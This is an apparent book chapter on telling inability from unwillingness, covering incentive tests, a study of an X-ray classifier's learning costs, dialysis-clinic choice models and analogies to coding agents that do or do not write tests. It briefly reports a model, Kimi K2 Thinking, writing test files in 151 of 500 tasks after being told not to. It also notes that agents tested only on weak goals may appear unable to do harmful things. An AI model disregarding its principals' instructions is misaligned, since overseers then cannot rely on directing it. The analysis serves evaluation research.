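Caplan's evidence on contingency management is a better answer to Sripada than the gun is, because staying off a drug takes longer than putting down a glass. If a heavy user stays clean for weeks in return for a modest payment, then doing so was feasible with that payment. This doesn't show that the user could have done it for years, or without the payment. We also can't infer much from it about attention or recurring thoughts, which may be harder to control.

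Sripada also asks why so many people seek treatment. Alexander estimates that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients come by choice. Suppose a woman with ADHD spends months on medication and therapy. If she most prefers being distracted, it is odd that she works so hard to stop. Even if she only wants to avoid disapproval, she still prefers being organised and approved of to being distracted and disapproved of, and on Caplan's theory she could simply be organised.

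Caplan asks whether anything would change if a patient said, "I've gotten tired of my self-destructive preferences, please help me". Sripada replies with a dilemma about meta-preferences. If the patient's wish to change is weaker than the preference it opposes, it is hard to explain why she spends months in treatment. If the wish is stronger, her behaviour doesn't reflect what she most wants, and something must be preventing her from changing.

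The dilemma leaves out the possibility that the woman may find resisting distraction all day exhausting but possible. Treatment that makes resisting easier could then be worth more to her than either giving in or resisting without help. So seeking treatment is good evidence that she finds control hard, but it doesn't show that she is incapable of it.

### What a response shows, and what silence shows

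When an incentive changes someone's behaviour, they were able to do the new act under that incentive. To conclude that they could have done it before, an observer has to assume that the incentive changed their goals but not their abilities. (*Separate changes to goals and to skill* examines this assumption.) Even if the assumption holds, the new act may have been much harder for them than what they were doing before.

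A person's failure to respond to an incentive is evidence of inability only if they understood the incentive, believed it, and cared about it more than about whatever stood in the way. The incentive must also not have made the act harder. Alexander points out that people who try to force themselves to sleep end up sleeping less, so a large reward for sleeping might keep a good sleeper awake.

Caplan's example of an unclear case is a heartbeat, which people can influence a little but can't slow to 10 beats a minute. Someone offered a fortune to do it wouldn't, even if they understood the offer and wanted the money, so the natural conclusion is that they can't. Threatening them with a gun would be a worse test, especially of smaller changes. Someone who can lower their pulse from 70 to 65 by breathing slowly might do it for a cash prize but fail when frightened.

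When a task requires sustained attention, the result of an incentive test depends on how long the incentive lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person meets 200 distractions in a working day and has an independent 99% chance of resisting each one. They would almost certainly pass a test with one distraction, but would have only a 13% chance of getting through the day without a lapse. A threat that lasted all day might raise the chance of resisting each distraction to 99.9%, and the chance of a perfect day to 82%. The observer would then know that a perfect day is usually possible under threat, but the chance on an ordinary day would still be 13%. The threat might have improved the person's chances by making them try harder or by making them more alert.

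When a skill takes practice, whether an incentive can produce it depends on the deadline. A beginner offered a million dollars to play a difficult piano piece tonight will fail, but may succeed if given two years, because the money makes lessons and practice worthwhile. Their success wouldn't show that they could have played the piece on the first night, although they could have started learning it then.

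Caplan makes a similar distinction in a footnote to *The Depression Preference*. Pressure can lead a person with diabetes to lose weight and reverse the disease, but this takes time, whereas a drinker can stop drinking at once. By that standard, some of the limits Sripada describes are constraints. Therapy can teach people to challenge gloomy thoughts so routinely that the thoughts lose their influence, but Sripada stresses that this skill is rare and takes training. A depressed person without the training can't use the skill right away, though they may be able to book a first appointment.

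### Incentives for a trained model

A trained language model isn't paid, and an offer of money in its prompt is only more text. Whether the offer has any effect depends on how training shaped the model's policy. A change can work as an incentive only if the policy already responds to that kind of change, such as an instruction.

Chen, Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 wrote test files when instructed to. The instruction probably did not teach the model how to write them, but a prompt with a sample test to copy might have.

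When an agent still writes no tests after an instruction, the developer needs to know whether instructions of that kind affect it at all. One check is to ask in the same way for something that the agent can certainly do, such as adding a comment at the top of a file. If it adds the comment but not the tests, inability becomes more likely, although an agent with a particular dislike of tests would do the same. A stronger instruction might settle the matter, or might have no effect. (*Measuring a language model's skill and then its use of that skill* reports what happened when researchers tried motivational prompts.)

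If an agent writes tests after further training that rewards them, the training may have changed what it pursues, taught it to write tests, or done both. The developer still might not know why it didn't write them before.

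## Skill as a fixed limit or as a cost: a test on an X-ray classifier

Alexander's runner went further each time the demon made a bigger threat. Perhaps he had a fixed limit a little above 7 km and usually stopped well short of it. Or perhaps each extra metre was harder than the last, and bigger threats made more metres worth running. The first account gives him one skill-limited set, whatever his incentives. The second replaces that set with a cost for each option.

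Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested both accounts on a neural network. They trained it to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, varied how heavily the training penalised missed cases, and compared what it learned each time. The results didn't fit a model with a single fixed limit but did narrowly fit one with costs, and all the differences were small.

### Two models of learning

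The network, CheXNeXt, gives each X-ray a confidence score between 0 and 1 for pneumonia. Training adjusts the network to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for scores that don't match the diagnosis. The researchers write the formula for the loss, so they know the goal of the training.

Caplin and colleagues describe what a network has learned by how well it sorts the X-rays into groups. In their data, 1.27% of the images are labeled as pneumonia. A network that had learned nothing would put all the images in one group, with a 1.27% chance of pneumonia. A better one might put a tenth of them in a group where 6% have pneumonia, and the rest in a group where 0.74% do. Each possible sorting is a *way of learning*.

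In *capacity-constrained learning*, the learner has the same set of ways of learning whatever the loss function is, and it uses the one that gives the lowest average loss. Caplin and colleagues think this matches most people's intuitive idea of machine learning.

In *costly learning*, each way of learning Q has a cost K(Q), and the learner minimises

average loss with Q + K(Q).

The costs also stay the same when the loss function changes. They are "pseudo-costs", because they need not match the computing time or electricity that training uses. A similar idea in computer science is *implicit regularisation*, in which training behaves as if the loss function contained an extra penalty for complicated networks.

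A fixed set is a special case of costly learning. If every way of learning inside the set has zero cost and every way outside it has infinite cost, the learner will always choose the best one in the set. Any behaviour that fits a fixed set therefore also fits some costs, so an experiment can reject the fixed set without rejecting costs, but not the other way round.

### Using what the network has learned

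Both models assume that the learner makes the best use of what it has learned, and we can test this assumption separately. Suppose we change every X-ray score of 0.3 to 0.5. If this reduces the average loss, the learner was using the wrong score for those X-rays. *Loss calibration* requires that changing all instances of one score to any other score never reduces the average loss.

The best score depends on the loss function. In the experiment, an X-ray with score a adds

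- −β log a to the loss if the patient has pneumonia
- −(1 − β) log(1 − a) if not.

The weight β is between 0 and 1. At 0.9, errors on pneumonia cases count nine times as much as errors on the others. If a fraction γ of the X-rays in a group show pneumonia, the best score for the group is

βγ / (1 − β − γ + 2βγ).

With equal weights (β = 0.5), the best score is the true probability, γ. With β = 0.9 and a group in which 10% have pneumonia, the best score is 0.5. A network that gave this group 0.3 would have an average loss of about 0.140 on it, compared with 0.125 at the best score.

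Caplin and colleagues plotted the network's scores against the actual pneumonia rates, and the points lay close to this formula for all the weights they tried. So the scores change with the goal as they should, but a doctor could easily misread them. At a weight of 0.99, close to the one CheXNeXt's developers used, the best score for an X-ray with an average risk of 1.27% is 0.56.

### Comparing what the network learned under different goals

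Let G(m, n) be the average loss, under loss function m, of a learner trained with loss function n. Before calculating it, the observer replaces each of the learner's scores with the best one for loss function m. The observer therefore compares ways of learning, without penalising the learner for giving scores suited to a different goal.

If the learner has a fixed set, then for every pair of loss functions

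G(m, m) ≤ G(m, n).

The learner found one way of learning when it trained with n, so that way must also have been in the set when it trained with m. If that way would have given a lower loss with m, the learner should have used it. This is the same test as for a coding agent with several assigned goals. Caplin and colleagues call a learner that passes it *strongly loss adapted*.

Costs allow some exceptions, because the learner may have rejected a better way of learning because its cost was too high. An invented example from the paper shows that some exceptions are still ruled out.

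| | Trained with loss 1 | Trained with loss 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by loss 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Measured by loss 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under loss 1, the learner ended up with a loss of 1, when what it learned under loss 2 would have given 0. That rules out a fixed set. Costs can't explain the choices either. The way of learning used under loss 2 would have to cost at least 1 more than the other to explain why the learner didn't use it under loss 1, but at most 0.5 more to explain why it did under loss 2, where it reduced the loss by only 0.5.

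If the learner swapped its two ways of learning, its total loss would fall from 1.5 to 1. It would still use each of them once, so its total cost would stay the same whatever the individual costs were. A learner that balanced losses against costs would therefore have made the swap.

If the bottom-left number is changed from 1 to 2, the better way of learning lowers loss 2 by 1.5. Any extra cost between 1 and 1.5 then explains both choices, but a fixed set still can't explain them.

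With more than two loss functions, a cycle of exchanges can involve three or more of them. Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proved in 2015 that, for a chooser who makes the best use of what it learns, some costs of learning explain the choices exactly when no cycle of exchanges would improve the total. In the machine-learning version, a learner that meets this condition is called *loss adapted*.

### How the conditions relate to WARP and GARP

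The fixed-set condition is similar to WARP, since both compare two choices at a time, and the cycle condition is similar to GARP. But in the shop, the observer knows what each bundle costs and infers its utility. Here, the observer knows the loss and infers the cost. Costs explain the learner's choices if, for every m and n,

K(m) − K(n) ≤ G(m, n) − G(m, m),

where K(m) is the cost of what it learned with loss function m. This is Afriat's inequality with extra loss in place of extra spending, −K in place of utility, and every multiplier λ equal to 1.

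Fixing the multipliers makes the test stricter than GARP, which ignores how much cheaper each rejected bundle was. In the example above, exchanging the two ways of learning reduces the loss by 1 in one place and increases it by 0.5 in the other. Because of that increase, a test like GARP that used only the direction of each change would find no violation. The cycle condition adds up the sizes of the changes, which makes sense because losses and costs are on the same scale.

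Knowing the goal also strengthens the fixed-set test. A single purchase can't violate WARP, but if the observer knows the loss function, one better available alternative is enough to show that the learner didn't pick the best option.

### The X-ray experiment

Caplin and colleagues used 112,120 chest X-rays and three pneumonia weights, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99. Training is partly random, so they trained the network hundreds of times with each weight (the paper gives both 400 and 480) and averaged the scores. Each image's final score came from 96 networks that had not trained on that image. The whole experiment took about 1,800 hours on graphics processors.

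These are the average losses, multiplied by 100.

| | Trained with weight 0.7 | Trained with weight 0.9 | Trained with weight 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured by weight 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| Measured by weight 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| Measured by weight 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

If the network had learned from a fixed set, training with each row's own weight would give the lowest loss in that row. This is true only in the first row. Training with a weight of 0.7 gives the lowest loss in all three rows, even when the loss function has a weight of 0.99. Caplin and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of a fixed set with p = 0.001, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

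The cost model passed the test. Losses here are in units of 0.00001. If the learners with weights of 0.7 and 0.9 exchanged what they had learned, the first learner's loss would rise by 2.548 and the second's would fall by 2.529, so the total loss would rise by 0.019. Every other cycle of exchanges would raise the total by at least 5.4.

The same numbers imply that what the network learned at a pneumonia weight of 0.7 must cost between 2.529 and 2.548 more than what it learned at 0.9. What it learned at 0.9 must cost between 4.463 and 9.938 more than what it learned at 0.99. In the working-paper version of the study, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) interpret this order by noting that most X-rays show no pneumonia. A lower pneumonia weight makes these images count for more, so the network acts as if costlier learning were worthwhile.

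### How strong the evidence is

The differences behind the rejection are tiny. Using what it learned at 0.7 would have reduced the network's loss by about 0.4% under the 0.99 loss function and about 0.1% under the 0.9 loss function. But most of the loss is unavoidable for a network this accurate, so it helps to compare the differences with the benefit of looking at the X-rays at all. By the same formula, giving every image the same score, chosen to minimize the 0.99 loss function, would produce a loss of about 1.54 on the table's scale. Training reduced that to 1.370, and using what the network learned at 0.7 would have reduced it to 1.365, making the improvement about 3% larger. That difference is still small enough for a fixed set to be a good approximation for most purposes.

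The p-value doesn't cover every source of random variation. Caplin and colleagues calculated it by resampling the images 10,000 times while keeping the averaged scores fixed. This measures how much the result depends on which X-rays were in the data, but not how much it might change if they repeated all the training. Averaging over 96 networks reduces the variation from training but doesn't remove it, and what remains might affect differences this small.

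The evidence for costs is weaker than the evidence against a fixed set. The cycle between 0.7 and 0.9 passed by 0.019, less than 1% of either change in loss used to calculate it. When the researchers resampled the images, the cost model's conditions held in only 53% of the samples. The model passed the test because the estimate satisfies its conditions, but the data would fit a slight violation almost as well.

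Caplin and colleagues defend the test's power by noting that it would have failed if the three ways of learning had been matched with the loss functions in any other order. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test passes when the actual matching has the lowest total loss, and unless there is a tie, only one of the six possible matchings can pass. A random matching would therefore pass one time in six. If the network had swapped what it learned at 0.7 and 0.9, the test would have failed by the same 0.019.

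### Other reasons for the result

A fixed set might also appear to fail because training doesn't find the best option in it. At a weight of 0.99, the 1.27% of images with pneumonia carry about 56% of the total weight, compared with 3% at a weight of 0.7. Training then depends heavily on roughly 1,400 X-rays, and the network may learn peculiarities of those images that don't help with new ones. Because the test measures losses on images the network didn't train on, this would appear as worse learning. The learner would then have a fixed set but an unreliable way of choosing from it, like the agents that plan badly.

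Caplin and colleagues give a more specific reason why training might act as if learning were costly. Training code often uses the loss to set how long training lasts or to adjust the options that control it. In this experiment, training slowed and eventually stopped once the loss on a separate set of images stopped improving. Changing the loss function can therefore change how much the model learns, even though nobody wrote the program to save effort.

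Multiplying the whole loss function by ten while keeping the pneumonia weight the same could separate these explanations. If learning is costly, the network should then learn at least as much as before, because the benefits of learning have grown and the costs haven't. The balance between pneumonia cases and other images would stay the same, so a problem caused by that balance should not change. Multiplying the loss would probably make little difference in this experiment, because its training method, Adam, largely cancels out changes in the loss's overall size. If so, the costs that Caplin and colleagues recovered would describe this network's response to changes in the pneumonia weight, and might not predict its response to higher stakes in general.

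In this study, the training procedure makes the choices, producing a different network for each loss function. A finished network turns an X-ray into a score and can't learn in another way, so none of these explanations is about its choices. We therefore can't infer from these results whether a trained coding agent would do more when its instructions made a task more important.

### Revealed preference in reverse

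This study started with a known goal and inferred the chooser's skill, either as a fixed limit or as a cost, whereas economists usually do the reverse. The researchers also needed the correct diagnosis for each X-ray to calculate how much the network had learned.

If both the goal and the costs are unknown, the conditions rule out very little. As Krishnamurthy points out, a chooser that is indifferent to everything and has no learning costs satisfies them all, whatever it does. This is the same indifferent agent as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Krishnamurthy excludes this trivial explanation by requiring the conditions to hold by some minimum margin. But the margin is an extra assumption, and the X-ray result would not hold if the required margin were larger than 0.019.

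In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2022) consider an agent who can acquire information before acting, and an observer who knows the exact cost of every kind of information. They prove that for any behaviour in a single menu that doesn't require infinitely costly information, some goal makes that behaviour optimal or something extremely close to it. So an observer who fully knew an agent's skill but not its goal could rule out what the agent can't do and predict hardly anything else about what it will do.

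For a broad class of cost functions, Lipnowski and Ravid show that an observer who knows the costs and has seen the chooser act with the full menu can often predict exactly what it will choose from any smaller menu. The observer infers the goal from the first set of choices and the costs, then uses the goal and costs to work out the new choices. This is also a way to test a proposed cost function without knowing the goal in advance.

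Even in the X-ray study, the researchers knew the goal only in the sense that they knew the loss function they had written. If training behaves as if that function had an extra penalty, K, for complicated networks, we could say that those networks are harder to learn, or that the training procedure has a slightly different goal and pursues it perfectly within a fixed set of networks. Both descriptions add the same K to the same loss, so they predict the same networks. Deciding whether K is a lack of skill or part of the goal requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the training code works. Caplan and his critics disagreed over the same question when they debated whether finding something hard is a kind of preference.

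### Limits that incentives move and limits they don't

Researchers have run the fixed-set test on people too, with clearer results. If someone has a fixed set of ways to look at a picture and earns a reward for each correct answer, raising the reward shouldn't make them more accurate, because the best way of looking is the same whatever the size of the reward.

*Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) applied this to three earlier sets of experiments. In one, by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, 52 people looked at 100 balls and judged whether 49 or 51 of them were red. A correct answer gave them a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, which rejects a fixed set (p < 0.01). The cycle condition held because the extra accuracy was worth more when the reward was larger.

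In another experiment, people counted between 38 and 42 dots. They were only about two-thirds as accurate in the lowest quarter of rewards as in the highest. But when the same people judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees, the size of the reward made almost no difference, and the test didn't reject a fixed set (p = 0.54). This is probably because people can recount dots to check their answer, but looking at an angle for longer doesn't help much. A reward far larger than any offered might still change the limit on judging angles.

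Costs didn't explain all the results either. In an experiment with polygons, accuracy fell from about 69% to 68% when the reward doubled from 16 to 32 points. A person who balanced effort against reward would not do worse for a larger reward. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but it violates both the cycle condition and the fixed-set condition.

One chooser can therefore have a nearly fixed limit on one task and a flexible one on another. An observer of an AI agent would have to run the test separately for each kind of work, because a limit on working out a correct output may not behave like a limit on checking a long file for mistakes.

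### What a choice reveals when skill is a cost

Suppose a coding agent can return a patch alone, with basic tests, or with thorough tests. Basic tests take 2 units of effort and thorough tests take 6. If the agent gives tests a weight of w, basic tests are worth w and thorough tests are worth 2w. The table shows each option's value minus the effort it takes.

| Weight on tests | Patch alone | Basic tests | Thorough tests |
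|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, chosen | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, chosen | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 4, chosen |

As the weight increases, the agent does things it didn't do before, although its costs are the same in every row. An observer who defined the agent's skill-limited set by what it delivered would get a different set for each weight. Only the set of options with a finite cost stays the same, and it contains all three.

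Using this largest set as the menu leads to a mistake. An observer who has seen the agent write thorough tests at a weight of 5 knows that it can write them. If the agent returns the patch alone at a weight of 1, the basic rule of revealed preference implies that it likes the patch alone at least as much as a patch with thorough tests. In fact, the agent values the tests, but less than the effort they take.

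The rule needs an allowance for cost:

value of the rejected option − value of the chosen option ≤ cost of the rejected option − cost of the chosen option.

If the observer knows the costs and the agent chooses the patch alone, the observer can infer that w is at most 2, because otherwise the agent would have written basic tests. If the agent chooses basic tests, w is between 2 and 4. If the set of options is fixed and every feasible option costs nothing, the right side of the inequality is zero, which gives the ordinary rule. If the rejected option has infinite cost, the inequality holds whatever the agent values, so the observer learns nothing about that option from the choice.

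An observer who doesn't know the costs can't set a limit on the weight w from either choice, because doubling both w and the costs would leave every choice in the table the same. The observer can set the limits if it can measure the costs in tokens or minutes and knows how much the agent values those. But such measurements may leave out some of the difficulty, just as the costs in the X-ray study need not match the hours of computing.

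Costs also complicate testing an agent's abilities with a strong incentive. In this example, raising the weight to 5 correctly shows that thorough tests are possible, but the agent would still leave them out at its usual weight of 1. The opposite error is more serious when the behaviour is harmful. An observer who has tested an agent only on goals it pursues weakly may conclude that it can't do the things it didn't do, when a stronger goal could make them worth their cost without any gain in skill.

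## Separate changes to goals and to skill

If 30% of coding agents return a patch with tests, the rest may be unable or unwilling to write them. Collecting more patches under the same conditions can't show which, but a change that affects only ability or only willingness can help. A *goal shifter* changes what an agent pursues without changing its skill-limited set, and a *skill shifter* does the reverse. With enough variation of both kinds, an observer can recover how common each preference and each skill-limited set is, and how often each pair occurs together.

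Economists have used this strategy for some time. Barseghyan and colleagues call it "two-way exclusion restrictions" because the observer assumes that some variables don't affect preferences and that others don't affect choice sets.

### A coding agent with and without a testing tool

Suppose a coding agent returns tests in 30% of its runs. The developer then adds a tool that makes tests very easy to write, turns it on in a random half of new runs, and finds tests in 50% of the runs with the tool. Assume for now that the tool lets the agent write tests every time and doesn't change whether the agent wants them. Assume also that the agent returns tests whenever it wants them and can write them.

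With the tool, skill no longer limits the agent, so it must want tests in 50% of runs. Without the tool, it wants tests and can write them in 30% of runs, so in 20% of runs it wants tests but can't write them.

| | Able without the tool | Unable without the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tests | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Doesn't want tests | Unknown | Unknown | 50% |

If wanting and being able are independent, the share of runs with both is the product of the two separate shares. Both are present in 30% of runs and wanting is present in 50%, so the agent is able in 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of runs.

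Without assuming independence, the share able to write tests is 30% plus the unknown entry in the first column. That entry could be anything from 0% to 50%, because an agent that doesn't want tests returns a plain patch whether or not it could have written them. That share is therefore between 30% and 80%.

If an agent's training rewarded tests, wanting tests and being able to write them are probably not independent, because the same training would have given it practice. If the agent is at least as able in the runs where it wants tests as in the others, the range for its ability narrows to between 30% and 60%. An agent might instead want tests mostly for complicated code, where they are hardest to write, and its ability would then be between 60% and 80%.

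Without settling this, the developer can already decide whether improving the agent's skill would be enough. Tests are missing from 70% of runs. In 20% of all runs, the agent wanted tests and only lacked the skill. In another 50%, it didn't want them, so improving its skill alone wouldn't add tests to those runs.

To fill in the rest of the table, the developer needs a goal shifter. Suppose an instruction makes the agent want tests every time without teaching it anything. In runs with the instruction but without the tool, tests appear whenever the agent is able to write them. If they appear in 45% of these runs, the agent was able but unwilling in 15% of ordinary runs, and neither able nor willing in 35%. If willingness and ability were independent, tests would have appeared in 60% of the runs with the instruction, so the independence assumption is wrong here.

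The instruction alone would not have been enough either. It shows that the agent is able in 45% of runs, but not whether it wanted tests in the other 55%. The agent could therefore have wanted tests in anywhere from 30% to 85% of runs.

### Recovering preferences and choice sets from smaller changes

Instructions rarely make an agent willing to do a task in every run, and tools rarely make it able to. Agarwal and Somaini prove in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (2025) that smaller changes can also work if the observer sees many of them. Their main example is patients choosing among dialysis clinics that may turn them away.

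In a slightly simplified version of their model, patient i values clinic j at

vᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ − g(yᵢⱼ),

where uᵢⱼ is the patient's taste for the clinic, yᵢⱼ is the distance to it, and g converts distance into lost utility. The clinic accepts the patient if

zᵢⱼ < πᵢⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is how crowded the clinic is when the patient needs a place, and πᵢⱼ is the level of crowding at which it would start to refuse this patient. Each patient goes to the best clinic that accepts them, or to none if they prefer some alternative that is always available.

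The observer sees the distances, the crowding and where each patient goes, but never u or π. Distance is the goal shifter, because it affects what patients want and has no effect on whom a clinic accepts. Crowding does the job of a skill shifter, because it affects which clinics a patient can get into and has no effect on which they like. (A refusal is an external constraint, but the mathematics is the same whatever removes an option from the feasible set.)

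The model allows any relationship between tastes and acceptance. For instance, clinics might prefer the kind of patient who prefers them. But it requires that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, distance and crowding are unrelated to the hidden tastes and cutoffs.

An invented example with one clinic shows how the two shifters work together. The table gives the share of otherwise similar patients who end up at that clinic.

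| | Clinic at its usual load | Clinic crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients 2 miles away | 60% | 40% |
| Patients 6 miles away | 45% | 30% |

At its usual load, the clinic loses 15% of patients when it is 6 miles away instead of 2. It would accept these patients, and they would travel 2 miles but not 6. When the clinic is crowded, it loses only 10% to the extra distance. The other 5% would also travel 2 miles but not 6, and the clinic would accept them at its usual load but not when crowded. Repeating this subtraction with smaller steps gives the joint distribution of tastes and cutoffs, cell by cell. Agarwal and Somaini extend the argument to any number of clinics by adding them one by one.

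The observer can also work out how much distance matters, provided there are at least two clinics. The patients undecided between clinics A and B are the same people whichever clinic is moved slightly further away. If moving A a tenth of a mile further away makes twice as many patients switch clinics as moving B by the same amount, then extra distance matters twice as much at A's current distance as at B's. The observer therefore doesn't need to assume that the tenth mile is as unpleasant as the first.

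The results apply only within the observed range of the shifters. If no clinic was ever more than five patients over its usual load, the data can't show which patients a clinic would refuse at ten over.

Agarwal and Somaini say that both shifters are necessary and prove it for crowding. If crowding never varied and some patients couldn't get into every clinic, the distribution of tastes would not be identified, even if distances varied without limit and g was known. A clinic's low share of patients could always be because few patients want it or because it turns many away. Researchers with only one shifter have to assume more, such as a particular model of how choice sets form. Some, like Aguiar and Kashaev, use repeated choices instead.

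### Dialysis clinics in California

Agarwal and Somaini applied the method to patients who started dialysis at about 550 California clinics between 2015 and 2018. Patients typically attend three times a week for several hours, so distance matters to them. The average patient had between six and seven clinics within 5 miles of home but travelled nearly 7 miles. This could mean that patients were choosy or that nearby clinics had turned them away.

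The researchers measured crowding as the number of patients above a target estimated from each clinic's own trend. They accounted for the trend because the patient count alone gave conflicting results. Over the whole period, a clinic was slightly more likely to take a new patient on days when it already had more patients, probably because expanding clinics have both more patients and more room. When the researchers compared only days within the same year, a clinic was less likely to take a new patient when it had more. Each patient above the target was associated with a wait about 1.6% longer until the next new patient started. Patients also travelled further when clinics near them were crowded.

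Patients might dislike crowded clinics, in which case crowding would change their preferences as well as their choice sets. Agarwal and Somaini reply that patients care about how crowded a clinic is in the long run, while their measure captures short-term changes. The measure's correlation from one year to the next was only 0.06. This makes it plausible that the crowding they measure changes only choice sets, but doesn't prove it, since a patient who visits on a busy day may not know that the clinic is usually quieter.

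They estimate that a patient's first-choice clinic would accept them only 59.1% of the time. A model that assumed every clinic accepted everyone gave misleading results:

- It overstated how strongly a clinic's size reflected its popularity, because good clinics that were full had sent patients elsewhere.
- It underestimated demand for some clinics that turned patients away and overestimated demand for some that took them in.
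- It mistook some refusals for unusual tastes. The spread of patients' unexplained tastes for particular clinics was equivalent to 4.8 miles of travel, compared with 4.3 in the full model.

The researchers tried a simple correction, treating crowding as something patients disliked and leaving out refusals, but their estimates of demand were nearly as biased as before. An observer could make the same mistake by adding "difficulty" to an agent's list of dislikes when the agent was unable to do the difficult tasks.

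The proof doesn't require any particular distribution of tastes, but the estimates assume normal distributions. They also assume that the unexplained part of one clinic's decision is unrelated to that of another's, so the 59.1% depends partly on these assumptions. In this model, the correlation between a patient's unexplained taste for a clinic and the clinic's unexplained willingness to accept them was −0.12. Assuming the two were independent would have been nearly right here, but that doesn't show whether the same assumption holds for coding agents.

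The two shifters also cause different patients to switch clinics. Patients who leave a clinic because it is slightly further away were almost indifferent between it and another, while those who leave because it refuses them may have liked it far more than the alternative. Similarly, a testing tool adds tests in runs where the agent already wanted them, and an instruction adds tests in runs where the agent could already write them. A developer therefore can't use the effect of one to predict the effect of the other.

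### Feasible sets that depend on preferences

The calculation with the testing tool relied on the developer switching it on at random. Suppose developers instead install it mainly in projects whose owners ask for tests. An agent that could always write tests, and wanted them in 50% of runs in those projects and 30% elsewhere, would produce the same figures even though the tool had no effect.

Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives an example with a food-delivery app. The app lists Aki, a sushi restaurant, Bella Napoli, a pizzeria, and Chiyo, an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from. Half the customers like Aki best, and the other half prefer Bella Napoli. The app targets Chiyo at people who like sushi, so 90% of Aki's fans see all three restaurants, and 90% of Bella Napoli's fans see only Aki and Bella Napoli.

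Every customer orders from their favourite restaurant, and adding Chiyo, an overpriced sushi restaurant, has no effect on anyone's choice. But 10% of customers who see two restaurants order from Aki, compared with 90% of those who see all three. Chiyo would therefore seem to make Aki, the other sushi restaurant, nine times as popular, an anomaly that psychologists call a decoy effect.

Wang proves that rational choosers can produce any record of menus and choices if the app gives different menus to different people. The app could have given each menu only to people who rank the option they chose from it above everything else, and every choice would then be rational. So an apparent inconsistency between menus is evidence of irrationality only if the observer has some reason to think that similar people faced each menu.

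The record still limits what preferences can be, if the observer also knows how common each menu was. Suppose half the customers saw each list. Both lists included Aki and Bella, so everyone who ordered from Aki prefers it to Bella. That group is 50% of all customers, made up of 5% who saw the short list and 45% who saw the long one. If everyone saw the short list, exactly half would order from Aki. If everyone saw the long list, Aki's share would be at least the 45% who already chose it from that list, and at most 50%, because the other half prefer Bella. Adding Chiyo therefore can't raise Aki's share.

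A coding agent's ability can depend on its preferences, because agents get better at what they practise. This leaves wide bounds on how often agents want to do something. If a skill assessment showed that agents could write tests in 60% of runs, and they returned tests in 30%, they could want tests in anywhere from 30% to 70% of runs.

### Several populations with one rule

Wang narrows such bounds to a single value by comparing markets in which people's preferences differ but the rule for assigning menus is the same. The chance that a person gets a menu may depend on their preferences, but only through what they would choose from that menu. For example, the app may be more likely to show the short list to people who would order from Bella if shown that list, but it must treat all those people alike.

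Suppose the app shows the short list to a fraction a of the people who would choose Aki from it, and a fraction b of those who would choose Bella. In one city, 5% of all customers see the short list and choose Aki, and 45% see it and choose Bella. Dividing 5% by a gives everyone in the city who prefers Aki to Bella, whichever list they saw, and dividing 45% by b gives everyone who prefers Bella. Together they make up the whole city, so

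0.05/a + 0.45/b = 1.

In a second city the figures are 6% and 36%, so 0.06/a + 0.36/b = 1. The only solution to both cities' equations is a = 10% and b = 90%, so 50% of customers prefer Aki in the first city and 60% in the second.

A menu of three options has three unknown fractions, so solving for them requires data from three cities. Preferences must also differ enough between the cities for the equations to be independent. Each additional city provides a check, because its equation should hold for the same fractions. The method fails if the company uses different rules in different cities, for instance to run an experiment.

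Wang's observer can see which list each customer saw, but an observer applying the method to skill would first have to check whether each agent could write tests. Suppose two companies train their agents by the same procedure, but more of the second company's agents end up wanting tests. The figures are again invented.

| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Able, and returns tests | 30% | 48% |
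| Able, and returns a plain patch | 15% | 6% |
| Unable | 55% | 46% |

Among agents that want tests, let a now be the share that can write them, and let b be the same share among agents that don't want tests. If a and b are each the same at both companies, the equations are 0.30/a + 0.15/b = 1 and 0.48/a + 0.06/b = 1, which give a = 60% and b = 30%. So 50% of the first company's agents want tests, and 80% of the second's. These figures include the agents that can't write tests, whose patches give no evidence of what they want.

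An ordinary goal shifter would violate the assumption of a common rule. Suppose an instruction made 80% of the first company's agents want tests without changing what any of them could do. The share able to write tests would stay at 45%, whereas in the table it rises to 54% at the company where more agents want them. Wang's method therefore suits separate populations whose skills developed along with their goals, while Agarwal and Somaini's suits a change made after agents' skills have formed.

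### Instructions as goal shifters

Instructions are the easiest way to try changing a language model's goals. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a single instruction made GPT-5.2, which had rarely written test files, write them on nearly every task.

But an instruction may contain a hint. "Write a test" gives little help, while "check that an empty list returns zero" supplies the correct output, which the agent may have been unable to work out. The instruction to GPT-5.2 also described how to name the file. The researchers' program counted only Python files with names of roughly that form, so part of the increase could have come from checks that the model would have written anyway but saved under other names. That would raise the count without any change in the model's goal or skill.

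An instruction may also change the goal less than the observer assumes. Chen and colleagues told another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, not to write new test files. The model wrote them for 488 of the 500 tasks without this instruction and still wrote them for 151 with it. Leaving out a file takes no coding skill, so the instruction evidently didn't fully determine the model's goal, unless the model lost track of it during a long job. An agent that doesn't write tests when told to may likewise be ignoring the instruction. The comparison is limited because the researchers ran each prompt once per task and the software differed between some of the runs.

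Researchers can keep hints from mattering by choosing tasks that the agent can already do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* pushed six families of models towards one end or the other of several dispositions, and measured the effect on questions easy enough that ability wouldn't limit the answers. In one example, a model with a preference for red has to pick the pot with more money. It might choose a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, but not over a blue one with $200. It can pick either pot, so the gap at which it switches indicates how strong the preference is. This measures a change in goals well, but the same push might have a different effect on a hard task, where acting on the preference takes effort.

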